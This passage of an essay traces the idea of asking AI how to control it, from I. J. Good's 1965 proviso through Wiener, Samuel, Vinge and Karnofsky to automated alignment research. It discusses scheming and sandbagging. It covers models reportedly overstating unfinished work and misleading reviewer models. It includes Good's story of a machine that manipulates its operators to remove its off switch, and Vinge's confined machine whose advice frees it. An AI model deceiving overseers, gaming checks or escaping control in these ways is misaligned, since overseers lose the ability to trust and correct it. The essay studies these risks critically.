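# Asking machines how to control them: from I. J. Good's proviso to automated alignment research

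## The idea of asking a machine how to control it, and what it requires

One proposal for controlling very capable artificial intelligence is to ask the AI how to do it. People may build a system that outperforms them before they know how to make it safe. Proponents reason that such a system should also be able to find the missing method, and that people could ask it for one as they would ask it a question in physics. The statistician I. J. Good made the first well-known statement of the idea in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list a blunter version among the readers' questions in the *Resources for Chapter 11* of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025): "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?"

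Researchers call the problem alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) explains that the word refers to a system's motives, not its knowledge or morality. An aligned system can fail because it is not capable enough for the job, and it can also help a scammer run a phishing campaign just as the scammer intended. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems aligned and to test whether they are.

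Much of the appeal of handing such research to machines comes from the shortage of people to do it. Transformer estimates that around 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, an early language model, and around 600 by 2025, still a small share of AI researchers as a whole. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that if AI systems take over the work of building more capable AI while safety work still depends on slow and scarce humans, the humans will probably run out of time. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and now leads a team at Anthropic, gave a different reason in *Alignment MVP* (2022), which is that people may not be able to find a lasting solution unaided.

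### What people might ask for

"Ask the machine" can mean several things. In the oldest version, people ask a system how they can control it. This creates a conflict of interest if the system has aims that its developers did not intend, because a good answer would put an end to those aims.

People can instead ask a machine about its more capable successor. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes such a plan. Many copies of Agent N work alongside human researchers on how to align Agent N+1. Together they estimate the probability, given all the evidence, that Agent N+1 is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2. Humans hand over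 a larger share of the research at each round. A machine may still pass on its own faults, even though it is not being asked about itself. Transformer compares the risk to the telephone game, in which an instruction to check work carefully could turn into "make your work look carefully checked".

The most modest request is for the machine to do research. People pick an alignment problem, decide how to score progress on it, and set AI agents to propose methods and run the experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for instance, agents try to reduce failures such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one at a time, and public benchmarks supply the scores. Nobody has to ask the agents whether they or any other system is safe. But this approach covers only problems where progress can be scored. The paper contrasts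 these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. The oldest version of the request depends on that task.

### Honesty, competence and checkability

The machine's answer is worth having only if the machine tells people what it knows (honesty), it knows a method that works (competence), and people can tell a sound method from a flawed one (checkability). Any of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

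Suppose the owner of a trading company knows nothing about bookkeeping and worries about fraud. The only expert available is the company's accountant, so the owner asks the accountant to design controls that would catch a dishonest accountant.

Suppose the accountant is skilled and dishonest, but the owner has a friend, a retired auditor, who recognises good controls on sight. The friend will catch every bad plan, but the accountant can still submit one mediocre plan after another and claim there is nothing better. The owner will reject them all and still have no controls. AI researchers call this sandbagging, which means deliberately withholding work that one could do. Carlsmith lists it as a danger that remains even when people can reliably tell good research from bad.

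The accountant could instead be honest but out of date, having never used the software that people now use to commit fraud. The accountant would offer the plan in good faith, but the friend would spot the hole in it, so the owner would again have no controls and would know they were missing.

In the final case, the accountant is both honest and expert, but the friend is gone. Although the plan is right, it looks the same to the owner as one a clever crook would have written, so the owner must either take it on faith or not use it.

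A mixed case is worse than any of these. There is no friend, and the accountant is honest but makes one mistake in the plan. Nobody notices it, and the owner stops worrying. Bowkis and colleagues similarly sort the ways their own plan could fail. A scheming agent may sabotage the research. Agents and humans together may find no method, but then the developers at least know they have failed. Or the research may contain errors that nobody detects, which would leave the developers confident and wrong even though the machine was honest.

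Honesty and competence are harder to separate in actual AI systems than in the accountant example. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, draws mostly on work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often skipped the difficult parts and then reported the job as finished. Yet when Greenblatt asked directly whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. Greenblatt had not seen them lie in a clear and obviously intentional way. Greenblatt thinks the models probably overstated their work because training rewarded the appearance of success, and does not consider it sabotage.

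That makes it related to reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The usual example is a coding system that gets around the tests instead of fixing the program. Greenblatt's evidence is one researcher's experience with unusually difficult tasks, and newer models have since replaced the two in question, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens now. It does suggest a third kind of accountant, who is neither dishonest nor incompetent but whose bonus has always depended on reports that read well.

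### The circle

People have little reason to believe a machine's answer about how to control it unless they can already trust it to be honest on that subject. If they can, they have already solved a good part of the problem they wanted to ask about, so they need the answer most when they cannot trust it.

Critics have put this in several ways, and the versions are not quite the same objection. The forum essay *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* presents the argument that if an AI researcher is smarter than you and you do not yet know how to align AI, you cannot trust that its work is any good. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith takes seriously a different objection, that AI systems capable enough to be of real help would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so developers would need a substantial amount of alignment before they could safely use them. Leahy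 and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, call this an "ordering error". A perfect method of checking answers would resolve the first objection but leave much of the second, which concerns the danger of running the machine at all.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms", because building the automated researcher is itself alignment work, and the last that people would do. Once they start it and take no further part, the whole arrangement is either aligned or not. Conitzer thinks getting some help from capable AI is a good idea, but doubts that people could do that last piece of work well and calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach.

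The strength of this argument depends on the word "fully". Carlsmith points out that an AI could do alignment research as well as the best human experts without a handover. The research could run on its own while people evaluate it and step in when they find a problem. Conitzer would reply that people may not keep up, because the process is too fast or the judgements too complex, and that they might then let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Judges deciding on bail already tend to defer to fairly simple risk scores, even though they know the setting well.

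### Two ways out

Asking a machine how to control it is circular only if people can rely on nothing but the machine's good faith, and only if the machine they can trust is as hard to align as the machine they need help with. Each assumption has a standard reply.

One way to avoid relying on the machine's good faith is to check its answer independently. People can often follow a proof line by line even if they couldn't have found it themselves. Leike relied on the same asymmetry in 2022, when he wrote that "evaluation is often easier than generation" and wondered what the best of a million machine-made alignment ideas would look like. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how far the asymmetry holds for safety proposals.

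It also matters whether people are checking the work itself or the process that produced it. Carlsmith observes that a reader can judge the accuracy of a string theory textbook by trying to follow its claims, or by looking at the process behind it, such as the professors' reputation and the peer review. Most judgements mix the two. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story like that. A superintelligent Bob could invent it easily, so the same story would be much weaker evidence.

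This is why scheming raises the standard. A manager's code review may catch every accidental bug and still miss the ones an employee hid on purpose. Human science offers limited reassurance, because scientific review has mostly not had to withstand large amounts of deliberate sabotage.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise work they could not judge unaided, often with AI assistance. For example, a hard question might be broken into small ones that a person can answer, or two AI systems might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. But relying on AI assistance brings back some of the trust that checking was supposed to replace. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research post, found that a separate copy of the model was useful as a reviewer, but that misleading write-ups sometimes misled it. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer was told to look for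 the exact type of cheating that had occurred.

The other reply is to start with a weaker system people already have grounds to trust. *Could we automate AI alignment research?*, a forum post from 2023, compares the circle to starting a car. The pistons must move before the fuel can ignite, and the fuel must ignite before the pistons can move, so an electric motor turns the engine for the first few seconds. Similarly, existing methods might be enough to align a weak system, which would help find better methods for people to use on a somewhat stronger system, and so on. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, this bootstrapping depends on Agent 0 not scheming, and on each step being small enough that Agent N can do the research needed for Agent N+1.

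Starting low also relaxes the requirements on the helper. In Leike's account, it does not have to be smarter than the best human experts, have access to the open internet, or even tell people everything it knows on a topic, "as long as it sometimes tells us helpful information". This requires much less honesty than the oldest version of the request does. Carlsmith adds that building a machine to do work its builders have not done need not be a paradox, since creating an AI that can automate physics would not necessarily require doing a great deal of physics. But the builders cannot count on the finished helper's assistance in making it.

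Bootstrapping gains nothing, however, if the helper is as hard to align as the system it is meant to help with. *Could we automate AI alignment research?* concedes that there are then two hard problems instead of one. A weak helper is also limited in how much it can help. The same post guessed in 2023 that AI below human level in general ability might do little more than double researchers' productivity. In January 2026, Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all the research code and doing most of the reading of test transcripts, while people could still read and understand what the models produced. That sounds much like what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", a period of development when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but, given the precautions in place, not capable enough to disempower humanity. Carlsmith is not sure that such a period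 exists or would last long enough to be useful.

Starting with a weak system does not remove the need for checking either, because somebody has to establish that the first system in the chain is trustworthy. In 2026, Transformer asked alignment researchers which benchmark or behavioural test they used to decide whether an AI system was ready to take on alignment research. They answered that they had none, and that they knew of no public benchmark for the purpose and no agreement on what "good enough" would look like.

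## I. J. Good's proviso of 1965 and his later change of mind

Irving John Good spent the Second World War at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, as the main statistician in teams led by Alan Turing and later by others. Banks (1996) recounts in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* that the teams used Bayesian statistics and some of the earliest computers to read German army and navy ciphers. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from a book about the dangers of AI, that Turing and Good also talked there about intelligent machines. After the war Good worked for British signals intelligence until 1959. Around that time, IBM hired him for a few weeks, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*.

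The argument about control takes up half a sentence of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The paper began as two talks, one at a conference in Los Angeles in October 1962 and one at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. Good finished a draft that April, amended it slightly in May 1964 and published it in 1965. Most of the paper is about the brain, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network and wanted to explain how groups of neurons might store memories and meanings.

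### From the definition to the last invention

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. This would cause an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, with the proviso that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

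Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong, because each improvement could be harder than the last, even for a machine that is a better engineer than anyone alive. The proviso does not depend on the explosion, though, since even one machine that outthinks everybody would raise the question of how to control it.

He also expected the jump to ultraintelligence to be cheap. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a poor investment, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If so, the "sweet spot" that Carlsmith hopes for might be very short, though Good does not draw this conclusion.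 He describes a period before the ultraintelligent machine in which people and computers do their best work in close partnership. He hoped that by about 1980 this partnership would produce feats impressive enough to attract large grants.

### What "docile enough" takes for granted

Of the three conditions, honesty is the only one that Good treats as uncertain. The phrase "docile enough to tell us" concerns the machine's willingness to tell, and he seems to assume that it will have something to tell. The definition implies only that the machine would be better than people at working out how to control it, since this is an intellectual activity like any other. If no method of control exists, even a docile machine could only report that it had not found one.

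By "docile enough", Good presumably had in mind a machine that is cooperative enough now to hand over a method of control that will keep working later, when the machine may be less cooperative. Limited cooperation could then give people lasting control, provided that the method is real. If docility meant complete obedience, people would hardly need the machine's advice, because they would already have it under control.

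Good does not say how anyone would find that out, and other remarks in the paper suggest it would be hard. He wants the machine to be fluent in ordinary language so that its instructor can teach it rapidly, and so that it can later teach the instructor. He also expects ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and asks, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Evaluating a principle may still be easier than inventing it, as Leike argued decades later, so these remarks do not show that checking would fail.

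Just after the proviso, Good mentions a science fiction story he had read in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that this need not be an insuperable difficulty, since the machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition". Although this machine has interests of its own, refuses a request and then rebuilds itself, Good asks only whether progress would continue. He does not consider whether advice the machine gave about itself beforehand would still apply to what it had become.

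Good comes closest to explaining how a machine would become docile when he says he believes people would educate it partly by reward and punishment, rather as they bring up a child. He proposes this as a way for the machine to learn language and meaning, and does not claim that it would produce obedience. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had already doubted that a machine could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient.

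### Survival, and a value of uncertain sign

The paper opens with a much bolder sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good then turns to the brain without saying what people need saving from. Barrat names the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and suggests that Good had seen machines help to save the world once and thought they might do it again. That is a reasonable guess from someone who interviewed Good's friends, and it fits with Good's work as a consultant to an American defence research institute from 1962 to 1964, while he was writing the paper.

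This opening fits poorly with the proviso. If survival depends on having the machine early, then waiting until people are confident of its docility is dangerous too. But if the machine turns out not to be docile, building it early only brings the trouble sooner. Good never weighs these risks against each other, although he does try to put a price on the machine. Another author had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggests that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, but remarks that "the sign is uncertain". The machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make the race redundant.

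Good adds that even a thousandth of a Keynes might be hard to raise without first building the machine, so he did notice one circular problem in the project, the financial one.

Good had a similar hope about the machines' effects on society. They would create social problems, but they might also be able to solve them, along with the problems that "microbes and men" had already caused. He had been more specific in a 1962 book chapter, quoted by Barrat, where he wrote that the machines would need to offer useful political and economic suggestions to make up for the trouble they caused, such as overpopulation once disease was gone and unemployment once efficient robots had taken people's jobs. As in the proviso, the machines are supposed to help solve the problems they create. But following bad advice about controlling the machines is riskier, because people may not get a second attempt, whereas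 a government can try a machine's employment policy in one region and drop it if it goes badly.

### The quotation without its condition

Barrat writes that people who quote Good almost always leave out two of his ideas: the opening sentence about survival, and the proviso. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, reproduces the passage from the definition onwards but puts a full stop after "ever make", where Good's sentence continues with the proviso. A page of Good's sayings on the website organism.earth does the same. Two examples cannot establish "almost always", but one of them, strikingly, comes from an institute whose main concern is the danger of such machines.

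Good is partly responsible for the omission of his proviso, because he leaves it out of the 1965 paper's conclusions. There he repeats that the machine will be the last invention people need to make, and adds a forecast that it will more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. Anyone who read only the conclusions would not learn that the first claim depended on the machine's behaviour.

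### Safeguards, operators and philosophy

Good did not always leave the problem of control to the machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early writing on AI risk by the forum user lukeprog, includes a 1959 passage in which Good already describes an intelligence explosion and says that it could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The machines' designers would have to do this before there was an ultraintelligent machine to consult.

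In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) again argued that people should prepare, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He thought it was not too early to start, because the possible consequences, good or bad, were so enormous. He hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980, the year by which he had once expected man-machine partnerships to be attracting large grants.

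The 1970 paper also explains why people could not rely on switching off the power. In the passage that lukeprog reproduces, the machine first recommends that its operators be well-paid older men who are not worried about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots, so that nobody is left to turn it off. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concludes that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", if possible, as they should with politicians.

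The first steps in this story are all sensible-sounding advice. Many people would want the operators at the off switch to be well paid and unafraid of losing their jobs. Someone who asked the machine how to keep it under control could easily receive these suggestions and welcome them. Five years after the proviso, Good had thus described what a dishonest answer might look like and why it would be hard to spot. Watching the machine's motives partly remedies what was missing in 1965, because people would no longer be judging the advice by how sensible it sounds. Good did not explain how to watch them, and "if possible" suggests that he was not sure anyone could.

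Good still did not give up on asking machines for answers. In 1982 he observed that philosophers had worked for 2,500 years without coming near to solving their problems, and wondered whether people needed solutions before they could design an adequate ethical machine. He could not rule out an approach in which people would build an ultraintelligent machine first and "then ask it to solve philosophical problems". The order of events is the same as in 1965, but the answer looks even harder to check, because nobody has a test for a correct theory of ethics, whereas engineers can at least test some controls.

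### Vinge's reply

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage, including its proviso, and objected to it. He thought Good had understood the runaway growth of intelligence but had not followed up its most disturbing consequences. Vinge believed people could not use such a machine as their tool, any more than rabbits, robins or chimpanzees can use people as theirs.

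The comparison alone does not prove much. Rabbits did not design human beings or choose what humans would care about, whereas people will build the first such machine, and Vinge says later in the essay that they have the freedom to establish the initial conditions. Good also needs the machine only to answer one question truthfully, not to be a tool in every respect.

Vinge makes a better argument when he discusses confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed surrounding superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge calls this Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and doubts that it would work. He asks readers to imagine being shut in their house with only limited contact with their masters, who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over what felt to them like years, they could surely come up with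 "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Under Good's proviso, people would also be asking the machine for helpful advice, in this case on how to keep it under control.

Drexler's side can answer that the masters could refuse to act on any advice they do not understand, however long the prisoner has had to prepare it. They would get less out of the machine, but they would stay in charge. Vinge thinks competition would make them give in. He argues that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of each advance in automation are so compelling that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. He also argues that building rules into the machine's mind strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and that people would choose the rival.

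### The note of 1998

Good ended up close to this position. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography. He wrote one, playfully, in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat later got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's former assistant and close friend. In it Good recalls the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, which he says he wrote "during the Cold War", and now suspects that "extinction" should replace "survival". He writes that international competition makes it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and that he thinks "we are lemmings".

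Barrat calls this a U-turn, and it does reverse the opening sentence. Good had written that building the machine early would save people, and now he suspected that it would destroy them. He already knew of the danger, having mentioned extermination in 1959 and an uncertain sign in 1965, but he now thought the bad outcome more likely. The note is only a few sentences long and gives one reason for his suspicion. Good does not seem to have revised the paper to match. When Virginia Tech, where he had taught since 1967, reissued three pages of it in 2005, the first sentence still contained the word "survival".

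Good does not mention the proviso in the note. He does not say that a docile machine is impossible, that it would lie, or that its method of control would fail. If the machines take over, presumably either nobody obtained a working method or nobody used it, and he does not say which he expected. The reason he gives is competition between nations. In 1970 he had still mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", in which computers would help countries to cooperate, but by 1998 he expected the countries to race. A race makes it less likely that anyone will wait for a docile machine, and it could spoil the plan even if one were built. A government might ask its machine how to keep it under control, get an honest and correct answer, and ignore it because following it would take a year and a rival was six months behind.

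## Wiener and Samuel: two objections from the 1960s

In 1960, two years before the first of the talks that became Good's paper, the journal *Science* carried a dispute about whether people could lose control of machines. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), argued in May that they could, because he thought a machine clever enough to help would be hard to command. Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher known for a program that played checkers, published a refutation in September, arguing that a machine had no will with which to disobey. Neither was answering Good, but both gave reasons to doubt his hope that a docile machine would tell people how to keep it under control.

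The dispute came when automation was spreading fast. Hong (2004) reports in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. Hong treats Wiener's essay as the symbolic start of a new way of thinking about people and machines.

### A program that beat its programmer

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common opinion that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in. From this opinion, many people concluded that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener's main evidence against the opinion was the checkers program.

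The simplest kind of game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces won and freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. An opponent who finds a trick that works can use it forever. A learning program also periodically reviews past games and works out which weights fit the wins better than the losses. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener gives the example of weighting command of the board, mobility and number of pieces at 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. The program then uses the new weights, so the old trick may stop working.

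Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs were markedly better than their programmers. He concluded that their programmers no longer had "completely effective control" over them.

This escape was modest, since a program that wins at checkers is doing what its programmer wanted, and Samuel could always turn it off. Samuel was also no expert at the game, and Wiener adds that he beat the program again after some instruction and practice. But Samuel could not predict its play. Wiener points out that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have had no trouble winning.

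### The clever slave

Wiener compared the problem to slavery, which he called self-contradictory as well as cruel. Masters want a slave to be subservient and intelligent enough to help them, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans had often dominated their masters, and he expected machines to come closer to dominating people as they became more capable.

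The comparison bears most directly on honesty, one of the three conditions for a useful answer. A slave who wants to be free has a reason to give bad advice about how to guard slaves, even if he is truthful about astronomy. But the Greek philosopher could also come to dominate without lying. If the Roman cannot follow the Greek's reasoning, he will tend to do whatever the Greek recommends, and after some years the Greek will be running the household. Checkability has failed in that case. Wiener does not separate the two problems, although they call for different remedies. The Roman could solve the problem of honesty by finding a loyal slave, but he would still be unable to check the slave's advice.

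The argument has weaknesses. Wiener gives no actual Greek or Roman example, and a human slave has aims of his own before anyone buys him, whereas designers have at least some influence over what a machine pursues. The word "complete" makes the claim easier to defend but less damaging to Good, who asked only for a machine docile *enough*. The comparison with slavery does not show that even this limited docility disappears as intelligence grows, which Wiener would need to establish.

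### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener's argument about speed applies whether or not the machine wants anything. He accepted that people could probably understand any machine they built, sooner or later. But this might take them longer than the machine took to act, perhaps by years or generations, and by then their criticism would be useless. Similarly, a driver who notices the danger too late will hit the wall even if the brakes work.

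Wiener also compared people in this situation to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who can't stand up because they can no longer sense their body's position. Similarly, people may have a working off switch but not know until too late that they should use it. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

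In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. His master comes home just in time to stop it. Wiener remarks that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's books for the right charm.

Good's proposal is to ask the machine how to control it, which would be quicker than having people find the answer themselves. A docile machine could also supply the information that the ataxia patient lacks, by reporting what it was doing and when somebody ought to stop it. But people would want to check the machine's answer before relying on it, and they would be checking at human speed. So Wiener's argument is mainly about whether people can check the answer, and it adds a time limit. The retired auditor in the earlier example would be little help if reading the plan took a year and the money was going to disappear within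 a week.

This objection is less serious if the machine writes out a method of control and then stands idle, because people can then spend ten years studying the text. It is strongest when the machine keeps acting in the meantime, or when people feel unable to wait, as Good himself came to expect in 1998.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage, which says that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a longer version of the sentence, which includes the words "Wiener, to the contrary". Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary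 intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer also wrote. He thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Some of Samuel's colleagues readily accepted the second option. In the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reports that the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon considered a person just as determinate as a computer. Samuel's choice between magic and illusion was too narrow, though, because one can also hold that human actions have mechanical causes and that people still have wills.

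Samuel was not discussing Good's proviso, but his view seems to have two consequences for it. First, people would not need the machine's advice about control, because a machine without a will cannot be disloyal or dishonest. If it did harm, they should look for the mistake in their own instructions. Second, the machine would have no new advice to give, and so no useful competence beyond its programmers', because any method of control it produced would be one they had already put in.

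The conclusion about new advice depends on what "put in" means. Someone who writes down the axioms of geometry has in a sense written down all the theorems, without knowing most of them. Burck describes a program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on logic. At least one of its proofs was shorter and more elegant than theirs. The programmers had put in the axioms and the search methods, but not that proof. A machine might similarly work out a method of control from facts that people had given it but had never combined.

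Samuel came close to granting this when he explained why his checkers program beat him. He told Burck that the program used no knowledge unavailable to people, but that its memory, accuracy and speed let it finish in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He meant that the machine was not superior to man in general. But his description also fits the machine that worried Wiener, and one that people might want to consult.

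### What learning does to Samuel's claim

Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, expected programs that would change their own rules and even instruct one machine to design a more powerful one. But he thought people would first have to show the machine how to proceed, and would need a still better understanding themselves to do so. In Burck's summary, people would therefore "necessarily be on top".

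In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He put the same reasoning there as a paradox: to make machines that appear smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine". He quoted the paradox again in a talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983). If he were right, Good's problem could hardly arise, because anyone able to build an ultraintelligent machine would already understand it well enough to control it.

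Learning weakens this step of the argument. Samuel wrote the rule by which his program adjusted its weights, but the program did the adjusting. Wiener accepted that the designer had built in the machine's unexpected intelligence "in one sense", but denied that the designer must have foreseen every habit that resulted. The gap between what designers write and what the program learns is far larger in today's language models, where a training procedure sets billions of weights and its designers cannot simply predict the model's behaviour by reading them. The developers of the models that Greenblatt tested did not write an instruction to report unfinished work as finished, although everything in such a model comes from its design, its training and what people give it to read. Samuel could call this habit a subsidiary intention, derived by rule from what the programmers specified, but that would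 explain where it came from without giving them any control over it.

Samuel admitted one possible exception. People might some day build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He guessed that this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because too little was known about how the brain's cells connect. He thought the odds would improve only as people understood thinking better, which would also improve their control. His reassurance depended on capability and understanding rising together, but engineers have since built very capable artificial neural networks, which resemble the brain only loosely, without understanding in detail how they work.

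Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), a comment on an older paper of Wiener's, he called Wiener's later concern an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". That is a reasonable verdict on the computers of the 1960s and 1970s. But Samuel also complained in the 1983 talk that learning was, in general, still not noticeable in AI systems, so by his own account those decades had produced few of the machines that worried Wiener.

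### Getting what one asked for

One of Wiener's dangers, that a machine may grant a request in a way the person never wanted, would exist even if Samuel were right that machines have no will. Wiener took it from W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father asks a wish-granting talisman for £200. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where his son works tells him that the son has died in an accident and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy.

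Wiener writes that magic in such stories is literal-minded, and that people should expect learning machines to be the same. Armies would have to train a machine for nuclear war on war games, since nobody had fought such a war. The machine would then pursue victory as the game defined it, even if this exterminated its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition. This is consistent with Samuel's claim that machines return exactly what people put in.

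Good's plan could fail even when all three conditions hold, if the machine answers a question literally. Suppose people ask for a method that will always let them shut the machine down. The machine honestly provides one, and they test it and find that it works. But by then the machine is running the electricity supply and the hospitals, and people don't dare shut it down because they never asked for a method that would keep those working. Honesty, competence and checkability are conditions on the answer, so they don't ensure that people have asked the right question. Wiener said in an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* in February 1964 that the automaton may give you what you ask for, "but it won't tell you what to ask for".

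Good's machine might do so, however, because an adviser as fluent in ordinary language as Good wanted would presumably notice the problem with the hospitals. Wiener's objection is therefore stronger against a checkers program than against an ultraintelligent machine. The objection still has some force, because a machine can understand what people mean without having learned to act on it, as Greenblatt's experience suggests.

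Wiener thought that asking a machine for the wrong thing was most dangerous when people could not check its progress until it had finished. Normally they compare the results so far with what they had hoped for, and turn back if necessary. If that comparison happens inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end, catastrophe is much more likely. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over. Advice about controlling an ultraintelligent machine may not get its final test until the machine is already powerful enough to resist correction.

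He was equally doubtful about failsafe devices, which steer a breakdown towards a harmless outcome. He wrote that they are useful against a danger already recognised but of very little value against an unrecognised one.

### Help without rest from thinking

Wiener objected to "gadget-minded people" who expected machines to take over difficult thinking, as the Greek slave might have done for his master. He wrote that machines will not give us a world in which we may "rest from thinking". They may help us, but only "at the cost of supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence", meaning the honesty and intelligence of the people who use them.

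Wiener's example of a good arrangement was machine translation. He proposed that an expert human translator act as critic and teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher would. The machine could offer several versions of each sentence instead of a finished text, and the expert would choose among them, so that criticism began early. The expert could get through much more work this way, but a translation office would still need somebody whose judgement it could trust. He thought the same applied, perhaps even more strongly, to machines for medical diagnosis.

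He also suggested a test that does not require an expert. One machine translates an English text into Danish, a second, independent machine translates it back, and a person who knows English compares the result with the original. This is an early scheme for checking work that the checker could not judge unaided. Wiener called the test necessary but perhaps not sufficient. It could fail if both machines matched the same English word with the same wrong Danish one, because the English would then come back unchanged despite the error in the Danish.

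Wiener therefore wanted an expert critic for anything important. He noted that nuclear war had no experts, because nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. Nobody has experience of controlling an ultraintelligent machine either, so it is hard to say who could critique its advice.

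## The tool AI debate of 2012

Samuel had argued that a machine has no will and so cannot disobey. Half a century later, Holden Karnofsky made a narrower argument. He accepted that some machines might have aims, but said programmers could build very capable AI without giving it any, and people could then ask for its help without fear of trickery. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and people had repeatedly asked it to assess the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

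In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. The institute wanted a theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals fit reasonably well with what people want, before anybody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karnofsky took to mean a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. He doubted that such a theory would make AGI safe. Even if 100 of the world's most able people with the most relevant experience had checked a formal argument that a design was Friendly, he put the chance that switching it on would lead to disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

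### A machine that shows the route

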